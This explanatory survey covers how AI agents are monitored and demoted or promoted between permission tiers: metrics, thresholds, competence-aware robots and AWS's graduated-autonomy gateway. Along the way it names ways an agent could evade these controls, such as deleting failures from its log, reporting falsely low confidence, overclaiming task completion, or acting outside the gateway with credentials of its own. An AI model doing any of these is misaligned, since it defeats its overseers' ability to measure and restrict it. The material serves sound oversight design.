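# AI agents that monitor their own performance and restrict their own permissions

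## How an agent restricts itself when its metrics fall

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, sending email or changing a router's settings. Whoever runs an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. They can fix these permissions at deployment or let them change with the agent's performance. Under the second approach, the agent automatically loses permissions when measures such as accuracy get worse, and regains them only after a period of better results.

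*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, whose agents diagnose and repair network faults in production at a large cloud provider. If the agents' failure rate on one category of incident passes a threshold within a set time, a "circuit breaker" moves them to a lower level of trust for that category. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, which is good evidence that such a loop can run at scale. He does not report how often the breakers tripped, so the paper is weak evidence that the loop catches a failing agent in time.

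### Agents, permissions and autonomy tiers

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents do tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a distinction that is useful for discussing permissions, between agency, which depends on the tools an agent has, and autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without a user's involvement. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, an agent with access to everything has little autonomy if it has to ask the user before each step.

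A permission is a rule that lets an agent take a certain kind of action, perhaps only on certain targets or only after approval. It can limit the agent's agency by taking away a tool, or its autonomy by making it ask before using the tool. Because permissions don't capture what the user wanted, an agent can stay within them and still do something nobody asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user meant it to do.

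An autonomy tier is a named bundle of such rules. Feng and colleagues define five, by the role left to the user:

- **Operator:** the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent share the plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for direction and preferences.
- **Approver:** the user steps in only to clear a blocker or sign off a consequential action.
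- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, nothing more.

Feng and colleagues argue that the tier is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Demotion depends on this separation because it lowers the tier without changing the model. Malik's scale runs from 0, where the agent suggests and a human executes, to 4, where the agent may also refine its own procedures.

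### Who measures, who records, who decides, who enforces

Some component measures the agent's recent work and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is on the wrong side of the threshold, the agent loses permissions, which it may later get back. Measuring the work, keeping the record, deciding how to respond, and enforcing the decision are separate jobs that different parties can do.

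Access-control engineers already divide most of this work among separate components. In the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, a "policy information point" supplies data, a "policy decision point" decides whether to allow access, and a "policy enforcement point" enforces the decision. The glossary has no separate entry for the record of actions, but with agents the record deserves one. A metric over the last 50 actions is only as reliable as the list of those actions, and an agent that can delete failures from the list can lower its error rate without doing better work.

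Systems called "self-monitoring" differ greatly in how they handle these four jobs. *When Your Agent Has a Health Problem It Doesn't Know About*, a post by an autonomous agent that blogs as timetobuildbob, describes an hourly script that checks what share of the agent's runs time out. The script compares this share with fixed thresholds (15% is a warning for any one backend, and 25% is critical) and leaves written guidance for the agent. Measurement and decision both run under the agent's own authority, and the only enforcement is that the agent reads its own note, so it loses no permissions.

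The trading bot in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) is close to the other extreme. In the paper's worked example, the trading platform measures the bot's behaviour, a blockchain records its permissions, its human owner decides whether to revoke them, and a wallet program on the blockchain blocks any trade the bot is no longer permitted to make. But elsewhere in the same framework, the agent signs its own performance logs. A signature proves that the log came from this agent and hasn't been altered since, but not that the figures were right when the agent wrote them down.

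In Malik's system, an agent does at least part of the measuring, since the Verification Agent runs health checks to establish whether a repair worked. The log is immutable, and a separate authorization engine sets the limits. A blog post on tianpan.co argues that a separate service has to remove permissions, because nobody can count on a malfunctioning agent to help repair itself. *RATION* (2026) goes further and puts a monitor outside the agent in front of every tool call. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, still lists "who monitors?" as an open question.

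### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of an agent's outputs or actions that are correct by some stated standard. Lassiter and Bent describe a strict benchmark that scores a response as correct only if the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, or rightly called none. This works because the benchmark comes with an answer key, known as the ground truth. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, summarising the work of Rao and colleagues, notes that reliable ground truth is often unavailable at scale in live use.

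*Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, replays a fixed set of test tasks and automatically demotes an agent when a metric crosses its threshold, either in these replays or in production. Replays are good for catching model upgrades that worsen performance, but they only cover tasks that resemble the test set. Real outcomes cover every task the agent performs, but they arrive late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that unless the system links a delayed outcome to the action that caused it, failures found after the review window count as successes.

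Software can also count errors that produce an error status. Cloudera's *Metrics reference glossary*, the documentation of a commercial product, defines "error rate" as the percentage of steps that returned an error status, so a step that runs normally but produces a wrong answer is not counted.

The easiest substitute for checking an agent's results is to ask the agent whether it succeeded. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-using agents' claims of completion with the actual results on 361 tasks. The stronger agent claimed completion 331 times and was right in 80.7% of those cases, while the weaker agent claimed it 214 times and was right in 44.9%. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, but the stronger one never did, although it left 71 tasks unsolved. A monitor that counted declared failures as errors would therefore have shown an error rate of zero for the stronger agent, which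 failed about one task in five, and no threshold above zero would have triggered a restriction.

### Override rate

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals or outputs that humans reject or correct. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which calls it the correction rate, computes it over a window W of outputs as

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) · Σ c(x)

where c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 otherwise. The number is easy to get, since every approval, edit and rejection already passes through the software. It also arrives much sooner than most real outcomes.

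The override rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer, so a low rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. It treats this as a sign that review can become habitual, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also depends on what counts as an override. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target environment. A system that counts only rejections would record no overrides, even though the agent would repeat the same mistake every time if it acted alone.

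There are also no overrides to count at Feng and colleagues' observer tier, where the agent has the most freedom, because the user cannot change what the agent does. A design that relies on overrides needs another signal for its highest tier.

### Latency

Latency is the time an agent takes to respond or to finish a step. It is the easiest of these metrics to measure without the agent's cooperation, because an external clock can time the request and the reply.

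Ramil and colleagues give the example of a trading bot with a baseline latency of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. They set the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the platform observes a latency of 280 milliseconds, the deviation of 80 exceeds the tolerance, and the system automatically alerts the bot's owner. She revokes the bot's trading rights in response to the alert, so the demotion itself is not automatic.

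The latency test is meant to detect whether somebody has swapped the bot's model for another one, and it measures very little about whether the trades were any good. A slow network triggers the same alert, and a substitute model passes if it answers within 45 milliseconds of the baseline. An agent that starts to skip its checks may get faster as its performance gets worse. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, adds in its guidance that latency measured only at the edge of the system doesn't show which processing stage is responsible. Rao and colleagues separate "operational" monitoring (is the service steady?) from "functionality" monitoring (does the system still work as intended?); latency belongs mostly to the first.

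### Setting the threshold

Suppose a monitor looks at a rolling window of an agent's last 50 actions and demotes the agent when 10 or more of them were errors. If each action goes wrong independently with probability p, the number of errors X in a window follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of a trip is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 50.

If the operator accepts an error rate of 10%, an agent with exactly that true error rate triggers the monitor in about 2.5% of windows, all of them false alarms. An agent with a true error rate of 20%, twice the accepted level, triggers it in 56% of windows, so the monitor misses it almost half the time. At 30%, the agent triggers it in 96% of windows.

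The 2.5% chance applies to a single window, but the monitor repeats the test. In 500 actions there are ten separate windows, and the chance that at least one of them trips is about 22%. A monitor that checks after every action also tests the overlapping windows in between, which raises the chance further.

The agent also restricts itself only after a delay. Suppose its error rate jumps overnight from 10% to 30%. The window starts with 5 errors on average. Each new action pushes out an old one and raises the expected count by 0.2, so the count takes 25 actions to reach the threshold of 10. During those actions, the agent still has its full permissions and makes seven or eight errors on average.

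Other settings move these numbers around:

| Window and trip point | Trips at 10% errors | Trips at 20% | Trips at 30% | Actions until the expected count reaches the trip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors in 20 | 13% | 59% | 89% | 10 |
| 10 errors in 50 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% | 25 |
| 13 errors in 50 | 0.1% | 19% | 78% | 40 |
| 40 errors in 200 | under 0.01% | 53% | 99.9% | 100 |

A short window reacts quickly but also trips on noise. A higher trip point prevents those false trips, but an agent with a 20% error rate then passes four windows out of five. The window of 200 looks best when delay is counted in actions, but 100 actions take ten days for an agent that handles ten cases a day. Ramil and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their observation window, and AWS warns that fixed alarm thresholds tend either to fire too often during routine traffic shifts or to miss a gradual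 decline.

Real errors also come in clusters, because one broken tool can make several actions in a row fail. This clustering makes false trips more common than the table shows.

How much an unnecessary demotion matters depends on who picks up the work. The tianpan.co post argues that an unnecessary demotion does much less harm than a missed decline, and suggests triggers such as an error rate above 5% over one hour. Without a minimum number of actions, a single error would demote an agent that took only ten actions in that hour. Every demotion sends work back to people, and Rao and colleagues note a concern that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of what they monitor. If so, a trigger this sensitive will tire reviewers and make their override rate misleading.

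### Taking permissions away and giving them back

A decision to demote an agent takes effect only when some mechanism blocks forbidden actions, which an instruction in the agent's prompt can't guarantee. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) recommends putting limits in the tool's validation layer, so that the tool rejects a forbidden call even if the model makes one.

Actions already under way need separate treatment. In the trading example, the bot has a $50,000 trade pending when its owner revokes its rights. Large trades have to wait 64 blocks on the blockchain before they execute. The owner submits the revocation 5 blocks after the trade is submitted, and it takes effect 20 blocks later. The trade has then waited only 25 blocks, so the wallet refuses it. Without the waiting period, the trade could have executed before the revocation took effect.

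Most designs remove an agent's permissions faster than they restore them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, demotes an agent immediately after a critical error, or after two consecutive work cycles with too many errors. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Promotion takes at least 3, 5 or 8 cycles, depending on the tier.

How much evidence should a promotion need? *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a formula. If an agent has had N independent trials without a failure, the largest failure rate ε that one cannot rule out at confidence 1 − δ satisfies

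(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ.

With δ = 0.05, ten clean approvals give an ε of 25.9%, so they cannot rule out that the agent fails a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes 29 clean trials, and ruling out one above 2% takes 149. These counts are minimums because repeated actions on the same resource are correlated and so provide less information than independent ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also acknowledges that the trials measure the wrong situation, because a demoted agent builds its record under review, while the operator wants to know how often it will fail without review.

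### Escalation

Demotion is based on an agent's record over past cases and changes how all later cases are handled. It differs from escalation, in which an agent hands a single case to a human because it is unsure, but keeps its permissions. Malik's system uses both. In addition to the circuit breakers, its agents estimate their confidence in each diagnosis and call in a human when it is too low.

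Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible office. At first an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers had the system send only low-confidence items to an expert. This saves experts' time but relies on the confidence score. If the system is confident when it misclassifies documents, it won't send them to an expert, and only a check of its record could then lead to restricted permissions.

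How well an agent escalates cases to humans can also be measured. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for agents, includes a clinical triage agent that raises an alarm when its confidence falls below 0.8. The targets are that clinicians take over and review a case within a median of 15 minutes and later judge 90% of escalations warranted. The second target doesn't count cases the agent should have escalated but didn't, so an agent could meet it while missing many of them.

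## Robots that learn their own limits from human feedback

An agent that hands hard cases to people needs a way to tell which cases are hard. It can use a fixed confidence threshold, or it can use a method from robotics, in which a robot learns from people's reactions where it may act alone and uses this to choose a level of autonomy for each action. Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato and colleagues introduced such "competence-aware systems" in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). They stated their assumptions exactly, so it is fairly easy to see which ones fail for language-model agents.

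"Competence" here means the most efficient level of autonomy for a given action in a given situation, taking into account the effort required from human helpers. A robot with an accurate estimate of its competence can determine when help is worth that effort.

### The model

The starting point is an ordinary planning problem. The robot has a set of states S and a set of actions A. It also has a function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost for each action, and it looks for the cheapest way to its goal. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, a longer journal treatment, pair every state and every action with a level of autonomy l. The robot's state includes the level it has just used, and its plan names both the next action and the level at which to perform it. Three further functions describe the human side:

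- **κ(s, a), the autonomy profile:** the set of levels the robot may use for action a in state s.
- **λ(σ), the feedback profile:** the robot's estimate of how likely the person is to give signal σ, for a particular state, action and level. The signals are approval, disapproval, override and no feedback.
- **τ(s, a, s′):** the probability that the situation ends up in s′ if the person takes over.

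When the robot acts under supervision, its predicted chance of reaching s′ is

λ(no feedback) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′).

A likely override therefore raises the expected cost of a plan before the robot has moved. The competence χ of the system is then

χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q*(s, (a, l); λ_H),

where q* is the expected total cost from that point on and λ_H is the person's true feedback behaviour, which the robot can only estimate. Because λ_H appears in the definition, competence belongs to the robot and the person together. If the person underrates the robot, its competence is low, however well it can drive.

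### A delivery robot at a crossing

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use the example of a robot that delivers packages on a campus and has to get across roads. At first its profile allows only the two lowest levels at a crossing. The costs in this table come from the 2022 driving simulation, simplified to a single crossing at which a refused robot hands over control:

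| Level | What happens at the crossing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person takes the robot across | 10 |
| Verified | The robot asks, and crosses if the person approves | 2 + 13r, where r is the chance of refusal |
| Supervised | The robot crosses while a person watches | 1 + 10q, where q is the chance of an override |
| Unsupervised | The robot crosses alone | 0 |

The robot starts without data and treats every possible signal as equally likely, so r, the estimated chance of a refusal, is 0.5. Asking has an expected loss of 8.5, compared with 10 for handing over control, so the robot asks. If the person approves nine of the first ten requests in light traffic, r falls to about 0.1 and the expected loss from asking falls to 3.3, so the robot keeps asking. If the person refuses eight out of ten requests in heavy traffic, the expected loss from asking rises to 12.4, and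 from then on the robot hands over control whenever traffic is heavy.

In this example, the profile still allows the robot to ask in heavy traffic, but the planner no longer picks that level.

The override rate at which the robot hands over depends heavily on the assigned penalties. A robot with permission to cross under supervision would keep trying until the person overrode more than 90% of its attempts, because an override carries no higher a penalty than handing over at the start. An operator who regards each override as a near miss could raise its penalty from 10 to 40, and the robot would then hand over once the person overrode more than 22.5% of its attempts.

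### Gated exploration

In light traffic, crossing under supervision might have a lower cost than asking. But the robot has never tried it, and its initial guess of q = 0.5 gives an expected cost of 6, compared with 3.3 for asking. If the robot relied only on these estimates, it would keep asking forever.

Gated exploration gets the robot out of this situation. The robot occasionally picks a level at random from those it may already use and those directly next to them. If the level is new, the robot asks the person for permission to add it to κ(s, a), for that action in that state only, and leaves the profile unchanged if the person refuses. In the 2022 experiments, a level became more likely to be picked each time it was passed over, so an initial guess that made it look unattractive could not exclude it permanently. If the person in the example agrees and then overrides one crossing in twenty,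 the cost of supervised crossing falls to 1.5, and the robot normally chooses it.

Basich and colleagues give a short proof that this rule keeps the robot "level-safe". If the profile starts with only levels the person would allow, and grows only when the person says yes, it never contains a level the person would forbid. The guarantee covers only what the person would permit, so it still holds when the person approves something dangerous.

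The rule can add levels but cannot remove them. A robot returns to a lower level only if new feedback makes the higher one look worse, and at the top level there may be no feedback. The driving simulation sets the chance of an override during unsupervised operation to zero. If a robot earned permission to cross unsupervised and its camera then began to fail, no human feedback would return it to a lower level. Malik's circuit breakers don't have this weakness, because they respond to failed repairs and don't need a person watching.

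The person and the robot share the four jobs. The person supplies the measurements, and the robot keeps the record. The robot chooses which permitted level to use, but the person decides whether to permit a new one. The robot's planner enforces the limits by considering only plans that κ allows, and the person can also enforce them by taking the controls.

### The simulated experiments

In the main driving experiment, an autonomous car drove between randomly chosen points on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, and had to handle pedestrians, blocked views and obstructed lanes. Basich and colleagues simulated four human supervisors. Three gave the correct signal with a fixed probability of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, and a random signal otherwise. The fourth supervisor's probability started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 with each trip.

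The measure of success was "level-optimality", the share of states in which the car used the level that would be lowest-cost if it knew the supervisor's behaviour exactly. With each of the four supervisors, level-optimality reached 100% across the states the car could get to. The supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as many signals as the more consistent ones. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 signals were enough to bring costs well below those of a car that always drove under supervision. The car also learned to route around busy areas where it would have needed a lot of help.

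A second simulation had the car pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Here it needed slightly more than 100 signals, partly because the gate was stricter.

The campus experiment tested what happens when the person judges the robot's actions by factors the robot doesn't model. The robot tracked only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open, while the simulated person also considered visibility, the size of a door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Without those factors in its model, the robot can't distinguish consistent feedback from random feedback. For example, if the person approves opening light doors and refuses heavy ones, a robot that ignores size has about half its requests refused in no pattern it can detect.

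Basich and colleagues therefore built a version that looks for states where it can't predict the feedback and tests whether an unused feature would explain the feedback. On random deliveries, averaged over ten trials, this version became almost 100% level-optimal, while the standard system improved by only a few percentage points. On a single repeated delivery, the standard system stayed below 40% even in the states it had visited. The improved version did much better in those states, but it never discovered that visibility mattered at crossings because it used only one crossing, where visibility never varied.

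These results are good evidence that the learning method works when feedback follows a stable rule. They provide little evidence about real supervisors, because every person in the experiments was simulated. The gate was also a program, so no human had to decide whether the robot was ready. It allowed the highest level when the likelihood of an override was below 15% in the navigation task or 5% in the passing task.

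The only human data are less encouraging. Two safety drivers in a prototype autonomous car overrode the system by braking or accelerating, and Basich and colleagues checked how well 11 features of the car's model accounted for the overrides. The strongest correlation between any feature and any type of override was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and the pattern of correlations differed between the drivers. The car's model evidently missed much of what the drivers were reacting to.

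### What the convergence result assumes

The central theorem says that, as feedback accumulates without limit, the system comes to operate at its competence in every situation. It depends on these conditions:

- The person's feedback follows fixed probabilities, which depend only on the current situation and the robot's action.
- The feedback is consistent, so the same situation gets the same signal at least a set share of the time.
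- Every combination of state and action keeps coming up.
- The right level can be reached from the starting profile through adjacent levels that the person would allow.

Under these conditions, the frequencies the robot observes approach the true probabilities by the law of large numbers, and its cost estimates become correct. Gated exploration eventually proposes every reachable level. Once another signal would have almost no value, the robot stops exploring and uses the allowed level with the lowest cost. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

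The theorem requires consistent feedback, but a person who approves everything without looking is consistent too, and the robot is then guaranteed to settle at whatever level suits that person's approvals. A separate assumption rules this case out, namely that the person understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting things it can't do. The robot can't learn its limits from feedback that carries no information about its ability.

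Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, relaxes some of the other conditions. It extends the guarantees to several human operators who differ from one another, and proposes a way to learn from people who react to what they expect the robot to do next.

### Language-model agents

A campus has a limited number of crossings, and the robot encounters each one repeatedly. A coding agent seldom encounters the same state of a codebase twice, so the condition that every situation keeps recurring does not hold. The agent has to generalise from similar cases instead.

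*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent in which a small statistical classifier, separate from the language model, scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the edit and how often the developer has refused similar ones. Depending on the score, the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a note, or waits for the developer. The language model has no access to the classifier's weights. The robots needed no separate check because their planners could only consider permitted plans.

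Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations, after training it on invented decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be consulted on four of the writes. Hedwig consulted the developer six times, including on all four of those writes. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, consulted the developer on two of them. The permissive developer needed no consultations, but Hedwig still made four, while Claude Code made none. With two tasks and no human participants, the test shows that the mechanism runs but gives little evidence of how well it would match a real developer's preferences.

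Real developers also change their behaviour. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users increasingly let the agent proceed without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. Basich and colleagues' method can accommodate a person who is still learning, provided that the person's feedback eventually stabilises. They consider that assumption reasonable as long as the system's capabilities stay fixed, but a language-model agent's capabilities change whenever its operator installs a new model. Hedwig keeps its learned weights for each codebase from one session to the next, so a replacement model would start with the trust built up under the previous model unless the developer revoked it.

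Approvals may not be informative either. In Hedwig's test, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a preference for fewer check-ins. The 97% approval rate Anthropic found among Claude Code users would meet that threshold whether or not the users read the prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when approvals are a formality, the agent in practice works at a higher level of autonomy than its policy states. An agent that learns from such approvals would then make that higher level its official one.

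### An agent that can only lower its own ceiling

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, July 2026) proposes an agent that can adjust its own autonomy but cannot change most of the system that controls that autonomy. The agent maintains a record of its own goals, abilities and limits. "Self-aware" refers only to this record and implies no consciousness. The owner sets the agent's autonomy on a scale from 0, where it only explains, to 5, where it runs scheduled work with nobody present. The agent may lower its autonomy by itself when uncertainty or risk rises, but it needs authorization from the owner or an external policy to go above the owner's ceiling.

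The agent estimates its ability from verified results, whereas a competence-aware robot relies on human reactions. Yang suggests modeling the agent's success rate on each type of task with a Beta(α, β) distribution, in which α grows with successes and β with failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β), so an agent that starts at Beta(1, 1) and then has 18 verified successes and 2 failures has an estimated success rate of 19/22, or 86%. The agent's own confidence may contribute to the estimate, but never as the only evidence. After a change of model or tools, the estimates should decay or be checked again, which addresses the problem of inherited trust.

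Separate services hold the permissions, the audit log and the hidden tests, and the agent can't write to any of them. The agent's part in the decision is to lower its own permissions. An overconfident agent may fail to do this when it should, and the ceiling on its permissions then limits the damage but doesn't prompt any correction. Yang doesn't specify how much uncertainty should trigger a reduction.

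How an agent returns to a higher level is also unclear. One passage requires authorization only above the ceiling, so an agent that had dropped from level 3 to level 1 could restore itself to level 3 as soon as its estimate of the risk changed. Another passage requires the owner's approval for any change that expands the agent's authority.

Nobody has tested the design. Yang proposes it in a position paper, with no implementation, human study or dataset. Yang hypothesizes that a self-model based on verified records would make agents better calibrated, and leaves testing this to future work.

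## Amazon's graduated autonomy design

Yang doesn't specify how much must go wrong before an agent loses autonomy, or how it earns the autonomy back. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published on the company's Architecture Blog in August 2026, gives numbers for both. AWS observes that most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which wastes most of its value. It proposes that every agent instead start with almost no permissions, gain more through a sustained good record, and lose them when the record gets worse.

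A scoring engine turns the agent's recent actions into one number. A tier system uses that number to set the agent's permissions, and a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks whatever the tier doesn't allow. AWS presents the weights and thresholds as a starting template, which customers can change.

### Five scores and four tiers

The engine scores each agent from 0 to 100 over a rolling window of 50 actions:

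| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether tasks end with the expected outcome |
| Safety | 20% | Respect for boundaries, use of permitted tools, detection of hostile content |
| Consistency | 20% | How closely the agent's use of tools matches its past pattern |
| Compliance | 20% | Quality of reasoning before acting, adherence to guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Absence of needless retries and wasted resources |

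The weighted average places the agent in one of four tiers. The last two columns follow from AWS's rule that an agent enters a tier 5 points above the bottom of its range and leaves it at the bottom:

| Tier | Range | Permissions | Enters at | Leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible | (start) | – |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Can also write; a human approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
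| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Can execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audits only afterwards | 96 | 91 |

Promotion is slow. A new agent starts at T1 regardless of its test results, and it moves up only if its score stays above the entry threshold for the entire rolling window. If this requires 50 consecutive scores, each averaged over 50 actions, an agent could need about 100 good actions to regain its tier after a period of poor performance.

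The system demotes an agent immediately if the agent's score leaves the tier's range, its safety score drops below a separate floor, or the system detects a prompt injection, which is text planted in something the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. AWS doesn't state how far the agent drops, but its description of the gateway suggests a drop to T1, because demotion reinstates the gateway rule that blocks writing, executing and deleting.

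The 5-point margin keeps an agent near a boundary from repeatedly gaining and losing a tier. For example, an agent whose score moves between 70 and 72 loses the Trusted tier at 70 and doesn't regain it until its score reaches 76. The amount of protection depends on how actions are converted to scores, which AWS doesn't specify. If accuracy is the share of the 50 actions that succeeded, each extra failure lowers accuracy by 2 points and the overall score by half a point, so it takes ten failures to use up the margin. If a failure counts against all five dimensions, it lowers the overall score by 2 points, so three failures are enough.

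Fast demotion also depends on what triggers it. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that, like Amazon's design, promotes slowly and restricts at once, but only when a readiness score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, the agent held more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 steps. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9 steps, because the rule almost never restricted the agent. A slower rule that compared the score with a fixed level left the agent with too much authority for about 10 steps in both cases.

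In AWS's design, the floor of each range is a fixed level, so a gradual decline will eventually reach it. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining a fixed level with a trigger for sudden drops, but they did not test the combination. They also used synthetic scores rather than scores from a real agent.

### The safety floor

Suppose an agent has these scores: accuracy 95, safety 70, consistency 90, compliance 90 and efficiency 95. Its weighted score is

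0.25 × 95 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.15 × 95 = 88.

That is well inside the Trusted tier, where the agent can modify systems without asking first. Yet a safety score of 70 can mean that operators have been rejecting 30% of the agent's proposals. AWS caps the safety score based on the rejection rate. A 30% rejection rate caps it at 70, so the cap is apparently 100 minus the percentage rejected.

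A worse safety score would barely lower the average. The other four dimensions contribute 74 points in this example, so the average alone would keep the agent Trusted even with a safety score of zero. AWS therefore sets an independent floor for safety and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its average. AWS doesn't give a value for the floor, however, and the agent in this example would keep its tier with a floor of 60 but lose it with a floor of 75.

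The design sets no minimum score for accuracy, so high scores elsewhere can offset a low one. An agent with an accuracy of 64 and full marks on everything else scores 91 overall, so it keeps full access while getting more than a third of its tasks wrong. Errors would usually lower other scores too, but an agent could get similar scores if it did the wrong thing with permitted tools, in its usual way and without retries. Because the scoring model is configurable, a customer could add a minimum accuracy score.

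The cap on safety is also ambiguous, because AWS bases it on the rate at which operators reject "proposed actions", which could mean either the actions a human reviews or all actions. In T2 a human approves only high-risk actions. If 5 of 50 actions go to a human, who rejects 3, the rejection rate is 60% of reviewed actions but 6% of all actions, so the cap is either 40 or 94. The cap probably stops mattering in T3 and T4, where people have few proposals to reject, much as in Feng and colleagues' observer tier.

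### Where the inputs come from

Some of the evidence behind the score comes from the agent itself:

| Input | Who produces it | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent | Compares it with past accuracy; penalizes overconfident failures at twice the normal rate |
| Stated reasoning | The agent | Checks that it came before the action |
| Tool calls and retries | The agent's behaviour, observed by software | Compares them with past patterns |
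| Outcomes of live tasks | Not specified | Compares them with expected outcomes |
| Rejections | Human operators | Caps the safety score |
| Seeded checks | Whoever writes the test cases | Compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones |
| Test fixtures | Whoever writes the tests | Decides whether a new version can ship |

An agent's stated confidence is weak evidence of its reliability, given that the stronger agent in *CURA* never declared failure. AWS doesn't take stated confidence at face value, and its double penalty discourages overconfidence. But an agent could avoid the penalty by always reporting low confidence, without being any more reliable. Stated reasoning is even weaker evidence if the system only checks that it is there, since any paragraph of text would pass. AWS also lists the quality of reasoning as part of compliance but gives no method for judging it.

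For the seeded checks, which AWS calls honeypots, the system inserts synthetic cases with known expected behaviour into a small share of live traffic. It then checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones, so the checks don't depend on anything the agent reports. Comparing tool calls is more reliable than comparing wording, because a model can phrase the same correct answer in many ways.

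An agent could still pass the check if it called the refund tool at the right moment but with the wrong amount, unless the check also covers the arguments. A small share of traffic also gives few checks, and an agent that mishandles one case in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten seeded cases without a mistake.

AWS also leaves unclear what a failed honeypot check does. Its diagram shows honeypot results going back to the scoring engine, but the text excludes them from production metrics. If they don't affect the score, a failed check can alert an operator but can't demote the agent, even though these checks provide the best independent evidence in the design.

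Before deployment, any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a run against test fixtures, which are cases with known answers, including injection attempts and requests to leak data. One unauthorized tool call in any hostile case blocks the release. A version that passes becomes the "last known stable version", which the system redeploys if safety later falls below the floor.

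AWS presumably means rolling back to a version before the one that failed in production, because the failed version is often the latest one to have passed, and returning to it would achieve nothing. Even a rollback to an earlier version can't undo a change the provider made to the model without changing its name, and AWS lists model updates as a reason agents get worse.

### Checks inside the process and policy at the gateway

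AWS blocks actions in two places. The first is code inside the agent's own process that examines every tool call before it runs. This code matches the text against known injection phrases, looks for passwords and keys in the arguments, flags destructive tools, and compares the call with the agent's usual behaviour. It also runs the confidence and reasoning checks. AWS describes all of these as fast first-pass filters that it never relies on alone.

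The second is the gateway, a separate service that all tool calls are supposed to pass through. It checks each call against written policies and denies anything they don't permit. One matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, and demoting an agent reinstates a forbid rule. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools out of the list it gives the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try them. An operator can block all calls through the gateway with a single deny-all policy, which typically takes effect within seconds.

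AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues, much like the tianpan.co post, that limits should be enforced outside the agent because an operator can't rely on the model to enforce its own. It adds that checks in the agent's code are more reliable than prompt instructions but become hard to audit when spread across many tools. The gateway covers only traffic routed through it, so an agent that also has a database password or can open its own network connections could presumably act outside its tier.

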